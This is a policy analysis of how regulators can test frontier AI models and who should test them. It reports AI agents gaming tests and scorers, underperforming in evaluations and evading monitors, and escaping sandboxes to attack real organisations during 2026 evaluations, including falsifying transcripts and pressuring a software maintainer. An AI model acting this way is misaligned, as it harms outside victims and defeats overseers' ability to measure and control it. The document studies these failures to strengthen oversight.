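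The reanalysis of the 2025 trial suggests a cheaper alternative to running an expensive trial for each new model. Testers could put the original participants' questions to the new model and have experts check the answers. The questions would be as vague and badly informed as those of real novices, unlike most benchmark questions. The test would miss how people react to better answers, because a correct reply at the start would change what they asked afterwards.

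A regulator could let a developer keep citing the last full trial if its new model answers the recorded questions no better than the models in that trial and has no new tools that would change how people work. If the new model does much better, the developer would have to assume substantial uplift or pay for a new trial. Full trials could then run every year or two, perhaps with several developers sharing the cost.

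### NIST's draft on uplift

NIST's testing unit, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), released a first draft of guidance, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announced the draft, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, now the official term for AI.

A drafter borrowing from SP 2400-801 should first check which kind of uplift a passage concerns. The unit's published list of work includes uplift studies "to measure AI-driven productivity across a range of tasks". Uplift is calculated the same way for an office worker who writes reports faster and a criminal who breaks into more hospitals. But for productivity it can be enough to measure the average user's gain, while a study of misuse may need to measure gains among the most capable few. Missing a small benefit is a minor error in a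 productivity study but could be a serious one in a study of misuse.

Any rule based on uplift also needs a threshold, which regulators can state as a ratio or as a difference. Heron raised the success rate of untrained people from 4% to 12%. Suppose it also raises that of computer security students from 60% to 72%. Heron would then meet a threshold of doubled success only among the untrained people, and a threshold of a 10-percentage-point gain only among the students. A ratio emphasizes gains among people who could hardly do any harm before, while a difference emphasizes the group in which the model adds the most successes per person. That second group may be much smaller, so a regulator would also need to estimate how many people of each kind might try.

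## Checking how the model behaved during the test

An uplift threshold, like any other, works only if the model took the test as the testers intended. Heron might recognise the test and behave better than it does for customers. It might also deliberately underperform, have seen the answers in training, or pass without doing the task. In any of these cases, the testers can follow their plan exactly and still report a wrong number.

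| What the model does | Effect on the result | How it can show | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | Too high or too low | Remarks about a test in its reasoning; different behaviour when the same task looks more realistic | How many runs contained such remarks, and the results with and without those runs |
| Holds back | Too low | Failures on easy tasks beside successes on hard ones; a jump in score after brief training on correct answers | Scores before and after that training, and anything in the instructions about the consequences of a high score |
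| Has seen the answers | Too high | Much better scores on old, public tasks than on new ones | When each task became public, when the training data ends, and the score on unpublished tasks |
| Exploits the scoring | Usually too high | A pass with no trace of the intended work | What counted as cheating, how many runs involved it, and the score under each way of counting them |

### When the model suspects a test

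In Heron's safeguard test, 15 of 500 requests got a forbidden answer. Suppose the testers also read the reasoning that Heron wrote before each answer, and in 200 cases Heron wrote that the request looked like a test. Only one of those 200 requests got a forbidden answer, compared with 14 of the other 300, a failure rate of 4.7% instead of the reported 3%. Criminals try to make their requests look ordinary, so 4.7% may be the better estimate of how often they would succeed. But the 200 requests may have been the crudest ones, which Heron would have refused anyway. Testers can check whether looking like a test made the difference by sending each request twice, once on its own and once within a realistic conversation.

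In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models remarked more often that they were being tested after being trained not to act covertly. They also found that this awareness made covert behaviour rarer. Part of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the models knowing they were in a test.

Counts of these remarks are hard to interpret. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about tests far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, but OpenAI cautioned that it may also have recognised them without mentioning it. For GPT-6 Astra, Forkast reports that Apollo found test awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. An official can't use that figure to correct a score, because a model that thinks its surroundings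 are fake may behave worse than usual, as AISI suspected in its supply-chain simulation.

A perfect score should be read with the same caution. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, a different test, Astra completed an attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests.

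### A model that holds back

Ordinary under-elicitation happens when testers try too little, and more effort usually reduces it. A model that holds back could do the task but doesn't, so better prompts and longer runs may not help. Suppose the testers run Heron again with one sentence added to its instructions, stating that a score above 50% will delay its release. It now breaks into 9 of the 40 practice networks instead of 22. Since only the sentence changed, the drop is strong evidence that Heron is holding back. An unchanged score would have been weaker evidence that it wasn't, because Heron might have guessed the consequences from the task alone and held back in both runs.

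Testers can't count on noticing deliberate underperformance in a transcript. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. The company stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They do not show that Astra underperforms of its own accord. Still, they are another reason to require training on correct answers, as in the auditing games of Taylor and colleagues, instead of asking testers to certify that the model did its best.

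### Answers the model has already seen

Suppose 25 of the 40 practice networks were online, with solutions, before Heron's training ended. Heron broke into 18 of those (72%) but only 4 of the 15 newer ones (27%). Its overall score of 55% would then reflect memory as well as skill. But the newer networks might just be harder, so the testers would need evidence that the two sets are equally difficult, such as how long human experts take on each.

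Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have already seen the material, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol, which supports the claim that it is the more capable model but doesn't support the 100% figure.

Regulators can keep some tasks secret. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that uses sequestered data, which developers cannot see beforehand. Secrecy lasts only until someone leaks or publishes the tasks. An agent with internet access can also look for the answers during the test, so the report should include what the agent could reach.

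### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate, using its standard set of software tasks. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The same runs gave three very different results.

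| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable default, since the model didn't do the task. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may underestimate the most that Sol can do. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it never did. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that were important to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. If a law applied to models with a horizon of at least 40 hours, whether it applied to Sol would depend on how cheating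 was counted.

Testers can do better by closing the loophole and repeating the affected runs. Suppose six of Heron's 22 successes came from a password that the testers had left in a file by mistake. Heron scores 40% if the six count as failures, 47% if they are excluded (16 of 34) and 55% if they count as successes. The testers then delete the file and repeat the six runs, and Heron breaks into four of the six networks without cheating, which brings its score to 50%. Repeating runs takes time, and a capable model may find another loophole. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the report should include that wording.

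METR still had to judge the risk without a usable number. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own figures to reach it.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because a developer that notices this would probably also notice more serious misbehaviour. A later model that seemed to misbehave much less could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Testers need to know how much misbehaviour they would catch to tell whether a model has improved or is hiding what it does.

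### When the written reasoning reveals less

Testers catch much of what they find by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said this was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together the July attack. But Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra's system card calls the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

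OpenAI adds that it has seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, it concludes that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

A rule requiring testers to "review the model's reasoning for signs of deception" would therefore provide weaker evidence about Astra than about Sol. An incriminating sentence is still evidence of a problem, but a clean transcript is less reassuring than it used to be. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would disappear. These detection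 rates are invented, and the real rate could be higher for Astra than for Sol, since Forkast reports that monitors that see only the models' actions do better with Astra.

Guidance can deal with this by requiring developers to test the monitor as well as the model. As with an automated grader, testers can plant known examples of the behavior the monitor looks for and report what share it finds. They can report separate figures for each new model, and for its reasoning and its actions. These figures are probably upper limits, since planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

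Regulators should also be careful not to count every suspicious remark in a model's chain of thought against the developer. Doing so would give the developer a reason to train the remarks away, possibly without changing the behaviour. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their chain of thought, because such training creates pressure to conceal intentions.

### Three tests that reached real targets

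In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of Sol and an unreleased research model with the usual filters switched off. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

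The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the secret code that proved success on any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built that check. An agent could have passed by submitting the code, and an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have recorded an impressive hacking result.

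OpenAI had missed several warnings, according to the company's technical report. In May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. Agents overloaded an internal software service on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

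On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

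Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That is fair about the false prompt, but it doesn't account for everything the models did. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

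The UK institute had deliberately turned on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A general security alarm exposed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that several cases came close to causing it.

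One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the nine Mythos runs are not independent evidence of how often the model behaves this way. In a capability evaluation, the same sharing would raise the scores of later runs, because those agents would start with help.

Unsolvable tasks contributed to overstepping at AISI as well as at OpenAI. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, and two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model could not reach its intended target. Requiring testers to check beforehand that each task has a legitimate solution would take little effort and improve the scores as well as safety. It would not be enough alone, since some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

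### What the October 2026 practices ask for

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for an agent's significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits on its task or undermine human oversight. An event that nearly became one is a "near-miss". An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company.

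To contain agents, the agencies recommend giving them only the access they need and, where possible, restricting them to an approved list of internet addresses through a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to limit communication between agents, state the bounds of each task in the instructions, and expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. An approved list would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents if someone had checked that it worked. AISI had allowed internet access because tighter limits make a test less like a real attack. It now intends to justify that access each time and to watch the runs as they happen.

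After an incident, operators should keep whatever the investigation needs of the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments and logs, including records of actions that the system blocked. According to the National Law Review, the logs should be tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. Tamper resistance matters because, in the July attack, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which requires the checkpoints. The Decoder reports that this work could take weeks or months.

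People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. METR had so much material that it had AI agents do much of the reading, though it describes them as often unreliable. Before restarting, operators should confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. OpenAI restarted two days after taking the compromised service offline in July, and a different flaw in the same service let agents escape again.

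The agencies recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach others. They also recommend that operators meet their legal reporting duties, share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and inform the public where appropriate. AISI did much of this in July. It contacted GitHub, the platform its agents had used, and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem, according to Pinsent Masons.

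The sharpest criticism is that the practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and give little advice on self-protection to victims that were not running any. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and a security vendor.

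The definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an attacker caused by hijacking the agent. That makes sense for a developer studying why its model misbehaved, but the damage to the victim can be the same either way. The author would like more attention to the accounts and access tokens that agents use, because the victim's own records of these are evidence the agent didn't write. A security company has a commercial interest in such advice, but the point about independent records is sound.

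The piece also reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm one that affected three companies. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so the Australian authorities would have had six days to save theirs, and the three companies' logs might already have been gone. A binding rule would need to set a deadline, in days, for telling victims. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but a report to the government helps victims only if someone passes it on to them.

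## Who runs the tests and who checks them

The people who know a model best usually work for the company that wants to sell it. OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' 2026 breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Guidance must therefore specify who tests a model and what outsiders need to test it properly.

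### Four kinds of tester

Heron's developer could have its own staff run the tests or pay a contractor, such as a security company. A rule could instead require a registered independent auditor, meaning a firm on an official list kept by a body that sets conditions and can remove firms. Illinois law already includes audit duties, and some 2026 federal bills have clauses on outside evaluators. Alternatively, a government unit could run the tests.

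| | Developer's own team | Contractor it pays | Registered auditor | Government tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The fullest, including weights and training records | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the rule guarantees | Whatever the law or an agreement grants |
| Expertise | Knows the model; may lack weapons specialists | Deep in its own field | Varies, though registration can set a minimum | Secret knowledge of weapons and attackers; struggles to match industry pay |
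| Time | Months, starting during training | Often days or weeks | As long as the rule allows | Up to 30 days under Order 14409 |
| Conflict of interest | Its employer wants the release | It wants the next contract | Small if someone else chooses and pays it | No stake in sales, but open to political pressure |
| Security clearance | Usually few staff or none | Some firms | Some firms | Yes |
| Freedom to publish | The company decides | The contract decides | The rule can guarantee it | Superiors decide, and secrets stay secret |

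An honest contractor can still give a misleading result. Suppose three firms use different methods, and each has an independent 30% chance of scoring Heron below the threshold for stronger safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 66% (1 − 0.7³). A developer that tries all three can then keep hiring a firm that scored Heron below the threshold, and that firm may sincerely believe in its method.

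A register solves this only if someone other than the developer picks the auditor. The body that keeps the register could assign firms at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. But a registered firm may not have the expertise a particular test requires. If only four firms in the country can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, random assignment among 40 registered firms will usually pick one that can't.

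A government tester can use secret information about how weapons programmes fail, which a private firm may never see, but the tester may then be unable to explain its conclusion. An official could announce that Heron is too dangerous to release, and neither the developer nor the public could check the reasoning.

These strengths fit different jobs, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer's team can run the long list of tests, outsiders can check a sample, and the government can handle the questions that require secret information.

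### Checking the developer with fewer tests

The sample can be small. Heron's developer reports that the model failed to get into 18 of the 40 practice networks. Suppose better testers would have got it into six of those 18. An outside team that picks six of the 18 at random, and tests them well, has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the wrong results. The team has to choose the networks itself, and it should concentrate on failures because a developer that wants a low score has no reason to invent successes.

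Two teams can also estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. The developer's staff found eleven ways past Heron's filter, and an outside firm added two. Suppose the firm had not seen the staff's list and had found six ways in all, including four that the staff had already found. The staff would then have found two-thirds of the firm's six. If the staff found the same share of all the weaknesses, the total is about 11 ÷ (2/3), or 16 to 17. The teams know of 13, so three or four probably remain.

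If the developer's staff and an outside firm each list the weaknesses they find, the overlap between the lists can be used to estimate the total number of weaknesses. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The method also fails if the firm sees the staff's list before testing. But a firm that never sees it will waste time on known problems, so the developer could hand over the list halfway through.

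### What an outside tester needs

When NIST asked for advice on Order 14110, several groups answered that outside testing would mean little without proper conditions. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, grouped these under access, independence, expertise and resources. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024), in *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments*, GovAI's submission, wanted red teams to include people from inside and outside the company, with enough access for the particular test. Neither response gives many figures. For Heron, minimum conditions might be these:

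- The version the developer plans to release, with a record of any later change. If the developer swaps in a new checkpoint on day 15, the tester should get the lost days back.
- A safeguards-off version, and permission to train it. Ee and colleagues warn that the ordinary commercial interface may not be enough, and recommend "research APIs", special connections that allow further training and access to related models. Prompts alone can miss an ability, as they did in the auditing games of Taylor and colleagues.
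- A token budget of 50 million per attempt, the larger budget in AISI's hacking tests. Five attempts at each of 40 networks would take up to 10 billion tokens and cost about $2,000 at the average price AISI paid. The tester also needs a fast enough connection. At an invented limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, 10 billion tokens would take 69 days.
- At least 20 business days with a working model, as in the EU's Code of Practice. Ee and colleagues offer a longer yardstick, OpenAI's six months of evaluation before it released GPT-4.
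- Complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning and the output of its tools, for the developer's own runs as well as the tester's.
- A right to state in public what the tester could not check and why.

Transcripts become more necessary as models act more on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and a tester who looks only at the booking will miss it.

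Testers need the right to state the limits on their access because a short report can look the same whether they had full access or almost none. METR included this right in the standards for evaluators it proposed in October 2026. Developers would also be open about access limits and redactions, allow private interviews with staff, and let evaluators publish on time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Private interviews would have been useful after the July attack on Hugging Face, because a transcript of the model's actions can't explain why OpenAI's on-call staff had advised against stopping the evaluation.

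Developers reasonably object to the second condition because the ransomware gang would like to steal a version of Heron without safeguards, and each outside team that holds a copy is another target. Ee and colleagues recommend structured access, in which testers use the model through a controlled system without receiving the weights. The developer could also have testers work on its premises, but it could then watch what they try, so the rule should restrict who at the company may read their work before they finish.

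Testers' need for resources can also conflict with their need for independence. If Heron's developer provides the computing, it can obstruct a team whose questions it dislikes. Ee and colleagues suggest public funding or publicly provided computing. Either would be trivial to provide for a $2,000 hacking test, but not for an uplift trial.

Ee and colleagues want the tester to decide the scope and methods. They advise against specifying technical methods in guidance because the methods go out of date quickly. This seems right for searching for flaws, but not for the fixed tests that a regulator uses to compare models.

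### The American government's tester

CAISSI, the NIST unit, comes close to some of these conditions. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, it then had agreements with five large developers. The agreements let the unit evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By the time of the announcement, the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

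CAISSI gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, which is little for this workload. That would pay for many hacking tests at AISI's prices, but participants' pay alone in an uplift trial with 860 people would take more than a quarter of it. The unit has also lost staff and has no permanent director. One director lost the job in April within days of getting it, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support, which is unusual for a company that the unit tests.

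The unit stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, so outsiders can't judge whether its evaluations were thorough or whether a developer changed anything because of them. In August, members of Congress began to ask why it stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, says that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help run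 CAISSI.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, even on subjects like biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also thinks the administration's emphasis on national security encourages secrecy and pushes aside other risks, such as those to privacy and civil rights.

One argument for putting testers close to power is that a tester far from it may find something important and be ignored. Supporters think closeness to the president's staff could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the unit's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

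Both sides may be right, and the arrangement would worry critics less if CAISSI still published its reports. If they appeared on a fixed schedule, readers would notice a missing one or a conclusion that didn't follow from the data. With no reports and an informal chain of command, the public couldn't tell if a finding had been suppressed. A sensible compromise would let the White House see each result early but not decide whether the unit publishes it.

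### The British comparison

By the Associated Press's comparison, the UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year. It has spent the money on things CAISSI would struggle to afford, including simulated company networks and studies of how scores change with token budgets. It has also kept publishing, and its reports in the second half of 2026 included results that embarrassed OpenAI and an account of its own failure to contain agents during a test.

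AISI shares CAISSI's main structural weaknesses. It belongs to a government department, so ministers could pressure it too, and it relies on developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. A developer that dislikes a report could offer less access next time. AISI's publications are some evidence that these weaknesses haven't silenced it, but readers can't tell from them what it left out. AISI also has eight times CAISSI's funding, so it is better able to withstand a dispute.

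### The NSA's two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake.

Suppose the NSA's secret benchmark has 40 networks and a threshold of 50%. Four of them have a broken component, so no model can finish them. Heron breaks into 19 of the 40, or 48%, and the NSA decides that it isn't covered. Among the 36 that work, Heron's score is 53%. The people best placed to notice the fault are the ones who built the benchmark, and Heron's developer has no reason to complain about a low score, even if it learns of the fault.

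As a remedy, the federation proposes that the Defense Department name outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as research institutions that depend on federal support but are run by contractors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

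The federation admits that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. But the government's access lasts at most 30 days. If an assessor used ten of them, the NSA would have 20 left. If the ten days were added to the 30, Heron's release to the banks would slip from 1 March to 11 March, and a developer might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. It would take less time and fewer resources to have the assessor check the benchmark thoroughly once, then retest only the models that score close to the threshold.

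The proposal deals better with pressure from developers than with the NSA's own authority. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and supports several of the centers. FFRDCs are supposed to give their sponsors objective advice, and they have professional reasons to do so, but a center that embarrasses its sponsor takes a risk. Choosing a center with a different sponsor would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department that would evaluate AI models and could compete with industry for staff. This new center could also check the NSA's work, though Congress or the Commerce Department would have to fund it first.

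The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners". Order 14409 gives none. Without them, a hospital group that wants early access to Heron to find vulnerabilities in its own network can't tell whether it qualifies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. This access could remove several limits on outside testers, since an evaluator inside the company could watch training and ask staff about decisions.

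Anthropic has so far gone further. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

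These terms followed a disagreement over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over publication, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets sometimes conflicts with publishing findings, since how a developer trained its model may be both a trade secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves.

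Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts here with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly.
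- The highest level, which METR has, adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the middle level.

An official who reads that "independent evaluators reviewed the model" should find out what level of access and publication rights the evaluators had. If an evaluator at the lowest level issues a clean report, the evaluator may have found nothing, or Anthropic may have approved only part of what the evaluator found. Anthropic has said it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

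Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they test are another problem. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Yet it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In 2024, Ee and colleagues had already listed the sale of other services among the things that can compromise an auditor.

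Accenture's evaluation work, led by its AI business Faculty, may still be good. Large consultancies, unlike most nonprofits, have the staff for it. But if Faculty found a serious fault, Accenture would have to weigh the report against its wider partnership with the developer. A rule could bar evaluators from other business with the developer for, say, two years before and after an evaluation. That would exclude some capable firms, so the regulator might at first let large firms qualify by disclosing their income from the developer, then tighten the rule as more evaluators appear.

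On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to something stronger, but nothing obliges OpenAI to go further, since both companies made their pledges voluntarily and choose their own evaluators.

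### The auditor in the White House accord

The accord of 29 September provides for less than embedded evaluators with employee-level access. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also agreed to work to keep their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

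An audit of intentions would catch some of the behaviour behind the July attack, but it could miss a dangerous ability that the designers wanted. If Heron's developer sells it to security companies as a tool for finding weaknesses, breaking into 55% of the practice networks is what the designers intended, and the auditor would have no fault to report. A criminal could still misuse that ability, so the accord's audit can't replace a capability evaluation.

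It is also unsettled who would act on an audit that finds problems. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. A board can stop a release faster than a regulator can, but its duties are to the company, and government officials can't verify a report unless they receive it. A rule along these lines would need to send the audit to the board and the government at the same time.

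Verification would also need people to do it, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord. Logan Koepke, of the nonprofit Upturn, wonders what role is left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders. One answer is that a public tester can give every company's model the same test, and companies can't dismiss that tester as they can a contractor. The second advantage exists only if developers have to cooperate, which the present agreements don't require.

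### Researchers without a contract

Outside researchers can run some useful tests without the developer's invitation. For example, a university researcher could open three accounts and split a request for help with a crime among them to see whether Heron helps. The developer might then ban all three accounts for breaking its terms of service. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research through the implied threat of such bans. They want a safe harbor, a promise that researchers who act in good faith will not be punished for revealing flaws.

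Official red-team programmes don't fill the gap. OpenAI commissions work from its outside network as it sees fit, and some members may take part for only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic, in its disclosure policy, expects security researchers to do the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That is sensible for someone probing a live customer database. But under the same rule, a researcher testing Heron's refusals could show one forbidden answer but not make the hundreds of attempts needed to measure how often Heron gives one.

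Companies can offer outside AI researchers protection without waiting for a law. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, has introduced a framework meant to give these researchers legal clarity, including those who study safety problems and unexpected behaviour (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). But adoption is voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide can decline.

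A Lawfare article calls the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, perhaps the biggest barrier to security research. It proposes that Congress turn the Justice Department's charging policy on good-faith research into a legal exemption. That would be safer for researchers because the department can change its own policy. But it might not help the researcher with three accounts, since an exemption from prosecution doesn't stop a company from closing them.

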